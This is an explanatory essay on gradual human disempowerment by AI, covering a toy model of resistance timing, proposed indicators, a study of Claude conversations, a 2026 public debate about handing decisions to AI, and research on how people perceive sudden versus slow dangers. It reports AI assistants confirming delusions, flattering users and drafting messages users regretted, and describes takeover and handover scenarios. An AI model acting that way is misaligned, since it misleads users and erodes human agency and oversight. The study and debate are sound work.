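A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. Let the pressure for change be the share of people who have noticed the problem and want to act, multiplied by the fraction of their original bargaining power that they still have. Suppose that share rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 years, while bargaining power falls steadily from 1 to 0. The pressure peaks after 10 years at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If reversing the loss of influence takes a pressure of 0.2, people can succeed only between about 5.5 and 14.5 years after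 the loss begins.

Now suppose awareness grows at the same pace but starts five years later, perhaps because people get used to each small change. Pressure peaks at only 0.14, so resistance never succeeds, even though by year 20, 75 per cent of people want it to. The numbers are invented, and real bargaining power wouldn't fall in a straight line. But the example shows how a large majority could notice the problem and still be unable to solve it.

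Resistance would probably slow the process if it came early, and could stop it in some countries, but late resistance is more likely to make the loss of influence abrupt. People whose votes hardly matter and who have no work to withhold may riot, and a government with automated police could suppress the riots and keep its emergency powers afterwards. Jedlička himself says that events could largely follow the gradual story for a long time and then end in a revolution that seems to come without warning. He adds that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades.

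### What could people measure?

Earlier warning would give resistance a better chance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each of their three systems. The economic indicators include labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed material AI produces, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI become. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts, policy and security, and how far democratic methods still affect outcomes.

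Official statistics have tracked labour's share of income for a long time. In the United States it has fallen to a record low of 53.0 per cent, but the decline began long before AI could have caused it. The share is also only a rough guide to who makes decisions, because it measures who gets paid.

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to a company figure in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Yet Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26 per cent of its research and development work in August. Someone who decides what to build and checks the result keeps a good deal of influence even if AI writes every line. AI's share of the code could therefore pass 90 per cent while people still ran most projects, and then hardly change as they stopped running them. Decisions are a better measure of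 influence than lines of code, though they are harder to count.

### Signs of deference in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, which two Anthropic researchers wrote with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, has some of the best data on people's relationships with AI. It analyses 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The researchers looked for three kinds of harm: a user might come away with false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

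Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Even at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

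The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. People who had sent messages that Claude drafted often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me", but most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. This fits the part of Davidson's counter-case in which customers prefer AI that flatters them.

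Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

The method could produce an estimate that is too high or too low. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate could inflate the estimate. If the model wrongly rated just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. On the other hand, the first filter missed roughly a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

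The study's definition of disempowerment limits it more than these errors do. Suppose a clerk loses her job to AI and then has an accurate and useful conversation with Claude about unemployment benefits. She has lost bargaining power, but nothing in the transcript would count as disempowerment. The low rates are fairly good news about chatbots, but they are almost no evidence about whether companies and governments still need people.

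### The argument among AI leaders in November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes little sense for people to keep driving once the machines are clearly safer. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical" decisions to AI, but also that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

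Rivals objected: Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought Amodei's earlier writing suggested otherwise. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

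The dispute shows that at least the people building AI are aware of the question, and it has begun to reach politics. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots". According to Mills, some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash. This somewhat supports Jedlička's view that people will push back.

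It is weaker evidence that they will succeed, because people can see a change coming, dislike it and still do nothing. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described this attitude in a Harvard lecture that he later published under his own name as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

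In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone with this attitude who was building AI at one of the big companies. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he didn't prefer this outcome, but the only alternative he could see was the one he feared most, that everyone might die. Williams cites her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote the essay, so the figure deserves some caution.

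The November argument was also mostly about a deliberate transfer of authority to superintelligent AI, which gradual disempowerment doesn't require. A company could refuse to ever let AI govern people and still hand it a few more hiring decisions, contracts and budgets each year, for reasons that seem sensible each time.

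## How people judge sudden and slow dangers

How people judge danger partly determines whether anyone objects to a long series of small steps. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with familiar hazards such as cars, cigarettes and nuclear power stations. They have found that people react strongly to dangers that could kill many at once, and that people get used to slow changes within a few years. They still disagree about whether the strong reaction is a mistake.

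### What makes a danger feel dreadful

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some judged the benefits and others judged the risk of dying. The risk group ranked the activities, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

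Finally, they rated every activity on nine seven-point scales, such as how well science understands the risk and whether people can think about it calmly. Two of the scales concerned speed, in different senses. One measured whether death comes immediately or later, and the other whether the danger kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once.

Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few patterns behind many measurements, to reduce the nine scales to two factors. As later studies defined them, "dread risk" covers dangers that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable and usually fatal, while "unknown risk" covers dangers that are new, delayed and poorly understood. The two speed scales therefore belong to different factors, because killing many people at once adds to dread while a long delay adds only to unknown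 risk.

The factors predict different reactions. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, reported that the more people dreaded an activity, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. The unknown factor had little to do with how risky an activity seemed.

According to *Rating the Risks*, experts' risk scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while other people's scores followed it only loosely. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of all 30 activities, although it killed few people in a normal year. They seem to have been thinking about disastrous years. When the researchers asked about such a year, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at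 least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an American government report, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths. The public probably overestimated the worst case, but it was reasonable to consider it, since average yearly deaths hardly reflect it.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the original study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the risks had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. The same two factors reappeared and together accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the nine ratings. Dread accounted for 37 per cent, up from 21 per cent in 1978, though both samples were too small for a precise comparison. Higher scores on the unknown factor went with lower perceived risk.

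The link with demand for safety did not reappear. In 1978 people had mostly wanted the riskiest activities made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Four of the activities show how loosely the ratings fitted together:

| Activity | Perceived risk (least risky = 10) | Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) | Calm (1) or dread (7) | Times safer people wanted it |
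|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 2.5 |
| Smoking | 56 | 2.36 | 2.69 | 1.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 7.9 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 6.00 | 4.49 | 0.7 |

Smoking kills slowly and one person at a time, yet people gave it a much higher risk score than flying. They knew it was dangerous but didn't ask for it to be made safer, perhaps because they thought smokers had chosen the risk. They hardly dreaded cars but wanted them to be almost eight times safer. Some answers are odd, since the same people wanted skiing to be twelve times safer but asked for almost no change to handguns. The survey took about 90 minutes and paid $3, so tired participants may have answered carelessly. Even so, the two factors now have much better support than the claim that dread leads people to demand regulation.

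### The road deaths after 11 September 2001

People may respond to danger differently when they have a journey to make than when they rate risks on a form. Americans flew less after hijackers killed some 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. Airline passenger miles were 20 per cent lower that October than a year before, and still 12 per cent lower in December. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimates how many people died because they drove instead. Driving is so much more dangerous than flying that, by Gigerenzer's figures, 12 miles in a car is about as risky as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

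He compared the number of fatal crashes in each month after the attacks with the average for that month in 1996 to 2000, with a small correction because early 2001 had been slightly worse than average. The number was higher than expected in each of the next twelve months, then returned to normal, as did the amount of traffic. The excess came to 1,505 fatal crashes. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

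Other researchers doubted that people had switched to driving at all, a dispute described in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019). Su and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that driving in the United States grew by 2.9 per cent in late 2001, about the same as its yearly growth since 1970. They found a clear rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where the attacks took place, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. In late 2001 monthly driving per person rose by 27 miles, compared with 10 miles in the same months of earlier years. Deaths rose where people drove more, whether or not they lived near New York.

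Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, also found extra road deaths after controlling for weather, road conditions and long-term trends. They estimated 327 a month in late 2001, while Gigerenzer's method gives about 336 for the last three months of that year combined. There is fairly good evidence that some people died because they avoided flying, but estimates of how many differ by a factor of three.

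Later attacks had different side effects. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took the train less for two months, but they didn't drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7 per cent fewer underground journeys than expected and 11 per cent more cycling on roads where the city counts bicycles. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists than expected were hurt or killed, while car casualties did not rise. In all three countries, people avoided the kind of transport that terrorists had attacked, but whether this put them in more danger depended on how else they could travel.

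### What people learn from safe journeys

The Americans who switched to driving had made thousands of car trips before, nearly all of them safe. Slovic and colleagues estimated the chance of a fatal accident at about one in 3.5 million per person per trip. Even a careless driver therefore gets home safely almost every time, and may conclude that careless driving is safe.

Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues demonstrated this effect in a 2004 experiment. They gave people choices such as losing 3 for certain or taking a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. One group read the odds, while the other learned them by pressing buttons that showed one possible outcome per press, as many times as they liked before choosing. The certain loss was accepted by 64 per cent of those who read the odds and 28 per cent of those who pressed buttons. Most people tried each button only about seven times, and there is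 a 48 per cent chance of not seeing a one-in-ten outcome in seven tries. Each group was small, but many later experiments have found the same gap between people who read the odds and people who learn them from experience. The gap shrinks when people happen to see a representative sample of outcomes.

People who learn about dangers from the news and from stories often make the opposite error. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed 15 times as many. The overall pattern may arise partly because people who are unsure tend to give middling numbers. But people particularly overestimated dramatic causes, such as murder and fire. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit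 of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

People also judge small, repeated risks differently depending on the period they consider. A house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has a 22 per cent chance of flooding at least once in 25 years. Someone who makes 40,000 car journeys over 50 years has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of them and a one-in-three chance of a disabling injury. In experiments by Slovic and colleagues, people who thought about a lifetime of driving were more favourable to seat belts than those who thought about single trips.

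### Getting used to slow change

These experiments are about fixed odds. When conditions slowly worsen, people's idea of what is normal can shift with them. In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues looked for this shift in more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States by measuring how often people mentioned the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* reports their finding that extreme temperatures became less remarkable as they were repeated, with people's idea of normal weather adjusting over about five years. The posts stayed just as negative in tone, so people seem to have disliked the weather as much as before even after they stopped finding it strange.

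Comparing each year only with the few before it can hide a large loss. American workers' share of business income has fallen by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year since early 2000. If the fall had been steady, someone who compared each year with the average of the previous five would have seen a drop of about 1.2 points every year from the sixth to the last, although the total loss had grown to almost 11 points.

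In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. Ecologists call this "shifting baselines". Ten years later, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, who had never seen the missing fish.

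Over several decades, this second process could matter more than individual forgetfulness. A doctor who practised before AI might notice that she now rarely overrules its diagnoses. A colleague who qualified twenty years later would have no memory of working without it, and might consider it reckless to overrule the AI at all.

Real frogs try to escape gradually heating water, unlike the frog people often use to illustrate slow dangers, which sits there until the water boils. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that healthy frogs struggled to escape as the water warmed, and that only frogs whose brains he had removed stayed. A few other nineteenth-century experimenters claimed that frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough, but modern biologists reject the story. The story also describes people poorly, since those in Moore's study still disliked the heat.

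If people overlook gradual dangers because small changes don't stand out, presenting the changes differently might help. Grace Liu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with about 800 people. Some saw a graph of a town's rising winter temperatures, while others saw whether the local lake had frozen each winter. The two records showed equivalent trends, but people who saw the lake record gave higher ratings of how much climate change had affected the town. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, which means a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues got the same result in further experiments.

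Their follow-up work suggests that this happens because people who saw the lake record tended to see a sudden break in it, even though the underlying climate had changed gradually. The method may therefore make people take a slow change more seriously by misleading them about how it happened. But the lake record also shows a real loss that a temperature graph doesn't make obvious, since a town whose lake has stopped freezing can no longer skate on it.

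Striking events in the real world change people's beliefs less reliably. Someone can remember a heatwave vividly without drawing any conclusion about the long-term trend. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* finds that record days have an outsized effect on how hot people think it has been. But it also describes a review of 73 papers on whether unusual weather changes people's beliefs about climate change. Some found that it does, while many found no effect, especially those with the best methods for establishing cause.

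### Is it a mistake to fear sudden mass death more?

Travellers who thought driving was safer than flying were wrong about the odds. It is harder to say whether people are wrong to care more about a disaster that kills 100 people in a day than about a hazard that kills 10 people a year for ten years. Many psychologists have called this greater concern a bias, because the number of deaths is the same.

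In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) argue that it is rational to fear sudden disasters more than slow ones, because sudden deaths do more damage to a population. Their simplest example has 40 people, with 10 in each of four age groups. At each step everyone moves up one group, the oldest die, and each young adult has one child. If a disaster kills five young adults at once, the population falls to 35 and then to 30, because their children are never born. If a disease instead kills one young adult at each of five steps, the population also falls to 30, but more slowly. The disaster therefore results in the loss of 20 more "people-years", where each unit is one person alive for one step.

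Bodemer and colleagues found the same pattern in larger simulations, including one based on the American population in 2010. The difference was greatest when the victims were children or young adults. In some simulations of a small population, it reversed when the victims were old.

However, the disaster and the disease begin at the same time in all of these simulations, so the victims of the disaster die earlier on average. This accounts for the whole difference in the simplest example. If the disaster strikes at the third step instead, halfway through the course of the disease, the total loss is the same, because the disease takes 4 more people-years than the disaster before that point and 4 fewer after it. The example is a good argument for preventing the deaths that would come soonest, but not for fearing deaths more because they are sudden.

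McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, criticise the use of people-years because the answer depends on how long one keeps counting. They ask instead which fears natural selection would favour. Some dangers, such as an accident while hunting, strike people independently. Others, such as a severe storm, kill a large share of those who carry a particular gene all at once. They calculate how much more each death from a shared danger slows the spread of the gene than a death from an independent one:

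inflation factor = −ln(1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of carriers that one catastrophe kills. The factor is 1.05 when p is 10 per cent, 1.53 when it is 60 per cent and 4.65 when it is 99 per cent, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100 per cent. This is because populations grow by multiplication. A group that loses 60 per cent must grow to two and a half times its remaining size to recover, and a group that loses everyone never recovers.

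This could explain why people dread mass death, but not when they should act on the feeling. McNamara and colleagues say that avoiding planes makes no evolutionary sense today, unless someone is travelling with a large part of their family. Their calculation also depends more on losses being shared than on their being sudden. A group that loses 8.8 per cent of its members every year for ten years has 40 per cent left, the same as a group that loses 60 per cent in a day. By this reasoning, a slow danger that reaches everyone, as gradual disempowerment would, deserves as much extra weight as a fast one.

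A better reason to worry about speed is that people need time to adapt. A country that can train 100 extra nurses a year can replace 500 nurses lost evenly over five years as they leave. If it loses all 500 in one week, it is short 500 nurses in the first year, 400 in the second and so on, a total of 1,500 lost years of nursing work. The same number of nurses leave, but many more patients go without care. Slow harm has this advantage only if the country notices the losses and trains replacements, and people whose sense of what is normal has shifted may not.

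A sudden disaster can also give people new information about a danger. Slovic and colleagues found that people took an accident more seriously if it seemed to be a sign of worse ones to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant may not have physically harmed any member of the public, but it gave people reason to doubt what experts had told them about reactors. Similarly, travellers in October 2001 could not know whether more hijackings would follow. Some of their fear was a reasonable response to new evidence, even if driving instead of flying was a bad way to act on it.

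Irreversibility is a strong reason to prioritize a danger, but slow dangers can be irreversible too. A species that dies out over a century is as extinct as one that a volcano destroys in an afternoon. Likewise, a loss of human influence could be permanent whether it took forty years or a weekend.

A danger's vividness is not a reason to give it priority. One way to check whether vividness is affecting someone's judgment is to describe a sudden and a slow danger in equally dull language, with the same number of victims, chance of recovery and time to prepare. If the person still cares more about the sudden one, they may be responding to how easily they can picture it.

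### Dangers nobody has experienced

Applying these findings to an AI catastrophe takes some care, partly because the original studies asked raters to judge the risk of dying. A takeover that killed billions would fit that question easily, but a world in which people lived long, comfortable lives and no longer had any influence might get the lowest possible score, even from someone who thought it a terrible outcome. The two factors also come from ratings of 30 mostly familiar activities, none of which threatened everyone alive.

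Dread may not keep growing with the size of a disaster. *The Risks We Dread* suggests that people are especially sensitive to dangers that could wipe out a typical circle of family, friends and colleagues. In the experiments, fear stopped increasing at around 100 deaths. If this holds for much larger numbers, people might fear an accident that kills a village about as much as one that kills everybody. They may therefore dread human extinction too little, even while dread makes them overestimate the risk of plane crashes.

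The difference between description and experience applies more naturally to AI. People know about AI takeovers only from descriptions, which tend to make people give rare events more weight. They learn about handing work to AI from experience, and usually the work gets done and nothing terrible happens. This could make people worry more about a takeover than about a gradual loss of influence, whatever the true odds. But in the experiments, the researchers set the odds themselves, so they could tell when people gave a one-in-ten outcome too much or too little weight. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, so a strong reaction to either danger isn't evidence of a mistake.

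Opinions about unfamiliar dangers are also easy to shift. Slovic and colleagues warn that people may have no settled values about outcomes they have never had to consider, so small changes in wording can determine their answers. In one study they describe, people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients survived each treatment, and others read how many died. The figures were equivalent, yet 18 per cent chose radiation with one wording and 44 per cent with the other. The wording affected doctors as strongly as everyone else. If a survey asks people whether they fear an AI takeover more than a slow loss of control, their answers may therefore depend as much on its wording as on their priorities.

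In 1985 the same researchers noted that genetic engineering, which most people had not yet thought about, had several of the characteristics that made nuclear power so unpopular. They predicted that it could meet similar opposition if it caught the public's attention. Genetically modified crops did meet fierce opposition in Europe, but insulin from genetically modified bacteria, which had been on sale since 1982, met hardly any. Both products came from the same unfamiliar science, but people with diabetes could see how they benefited from the insulin.

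## Does talk of AI catastrophe draw attention from slower harms?

Some critics think that warnings about an AI takeover do harm because public attention is limited and the warnings draw it away from the damage AI is already doing. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of the UK House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

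Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find versions of the charge in remarks by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and by Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta. They reconstruct it as the claim that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

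Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown the first effect. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and investors' money could also pay for work on present harms. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme AI risks, but the reply is sound because the critics have described a plausible mechanism without measuring it.

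People who worry about gradual disempowerment have a related complaint. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI risk scenarios usually involve a relatively sudden loss of control. The blogger jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, suggests that people who worry about extreme risks don't see job losses as their concern, partly because so many others already discuss them. A subject such as job loss can then get plenty of attention while hardly anyone studies how it might lead to permanent disempowerment. But these writers want a broader discussion of existential risk, whereas *Nature* wanted less discussion of it.

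### What alarming headlines did to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe draws the public's attention from slower harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

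Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

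The existential headlines did make people take existential risk more seriously. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. Mostly they didn't:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
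|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
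| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

The drop of 0.42 is what the critics would predict, and it only just misses that threshold, so it shouldn't be ignored. But the drop disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one per category. Calculating back from that experiment's p-value suggests that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect on this measure is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

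People in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps some gave high scores to anything bad, or didn't take the existential statements literally.

A more basic limit of the experiments is that a rating scale lets people worry about everything at once. Someone who rates extinction a 9 can still rate biased hiring software just as high. Editors and ministers have to choose, because a front page or a parliamentary timetable has a fixed amount of room. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to one brief reading, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. Their results are good evidence that alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about present harms, but they can't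 show whether institutions neglect those harms.

### What an experiment on speed would need

The distinction between existential and immediate harms also differs from the one between sudden and slow harms. Immediate harms can be sudden, like an AI-driven market crash, or slow, like the steady disappearance of translators' jobs. A sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment could both be existential. A reader who fears extinction more than biased software may be responding to the number of victims, the expected date, or how strange the danger sounds, rather than to its speed.

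To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to describe the same loss to two groups in different ways. Both groups could read that there is a 5 per cent chance that people will have permanently lost any say over governments and companies by 2050, and that nobody can prevent this after 2035. One group would read that the loss happens over a weekend in 2050, and the other that it happens gradually over the preceding twenty years. Because the gradual loss also starts earlier, and readers may care more about what comes soon, a third group should read about a gradual loss that begins in 2050.

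The researchers would then need to ask people to divide a fixed budget between this danger and others, since ratings alone don't force a choice. They should also check that readers understood the two outcomes as equally bad and equally permanent. They would need about 400 people per group, far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

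In real life, people may fear a slow danger less because they expect someone to stop it. Fixing the odds at 5 per cent is a drawback because it removes that belief from the experiment. A second version could leave out the odds and ask readers to estimate them.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied speed in this way. The closest is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction haven't moved the public to sustained action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the critics may have overestimated how much attention talk of extinction can attract.

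One of their explanations does involve speed. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a process that keeps doubling can look harmless for most of its course. Something that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, and about half of that growth comes in the last four months. This could make people underestimate both a fast AI takeoff and a slow loss of influence that compounds. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of speed, because messages about jobs are also closer to people's lives and easier to believe than messages about extinction.

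### Worry and attention during the pandemic

The claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from slower harms resembles the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry". She proposed in the 1990s that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Studies after the 2008 recession seemed to support this, finding that concern about climate change fell as economic fears grew.

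COVID-19 was a much harsher test of whether a new worry displaces an old one. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Three of four measures of climate change's perceived seriousness did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19.

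Yet people talked about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80 per cent less climate content as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires, then dropped again.

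Weber helped test the two effects together in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which used data from the United States, Italy and China. It found that as attention to and worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change didn't. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It reported that people who grew more worried about the virus also tended to grow more worried about the climate. Attention to terrorism fell too, but attention to unemployment and the economy rose, presumably because the pandemic was threatening people's jobs.

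Tweets about climate change became less fearful and angry as COVID-19 cases rose, which could mean that some people did worry less about it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls the earlier findings mixed, and adds that people in an emergency may deliberately set aside a long-term danger for a while. That would be a sensible decision rather than a lack of concern. Climate campaigns were also unusually prominent in 2019, so British concern about climate change might have risen further without the virus.

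Still, the separation between worry and attention fits the AI experiments fairly well. People who read alarming headlines kept their other worries, and in the first experiment some of those worries grew. If the pandemic is a guide, a dramatic story about AI takeover could push slower harms out of the news while leaving people just as concerned about them. It might also draw attention to related subjects, as the pandemic drew attention to unemployment.

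Critics and defenders of takeover warnings can also misunderstand each other because a topic's share of attention may fall while the amount rises. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI, 20 of them on slow harms. If a takeover scare raises the total to 200, with 30 on slow harms, readers get 10 more articles about slow harms even though the share falls from 20 to 15 per cent. That helps someone who wants voters to hear about slow harms at all, but not someone who wants those harms to get priority over takeovers.

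### Harms that are hard to see

Slow harms might get little attention even if nobody mentioned extinction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper, argues that safety work overlooks harms that build up through everyday use, a problem it calls "trajectory neglect". It uses "accumulative" more loosely than Kasirzadeh does, to include harms that needn't end in a collapse.

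They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether an argument proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is kind, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read any one of them would find nothing wrong. Over several months, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and repeats them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms are hard to see. First, there is no striking event to report and often no document to inspect. Second, cause and effect are hard to separate, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and talking to chatbots may make people lonelier. Third, investigators have to decide what to measure and for how long, and an average can mislead them. For example, if one user in ten became 18 points lonelier on a 100-point scale while the other nine became 2 points less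 lonely, the average wouldn't change.

Li and colleagues make clear that all of this is argument. They did not measure how much attention different AI risks receive, and they present their claim that chatbots could influence people more closely than social media feeds do as a hypothesis. The data they cite come from other studies. One found that users whose angry moral posts won approval were more likely to post that way again. Another found that social media use was linked to better moods in some teenagers and worse moods in others. Research on AI companions has even found short-term reductions in loneliness.

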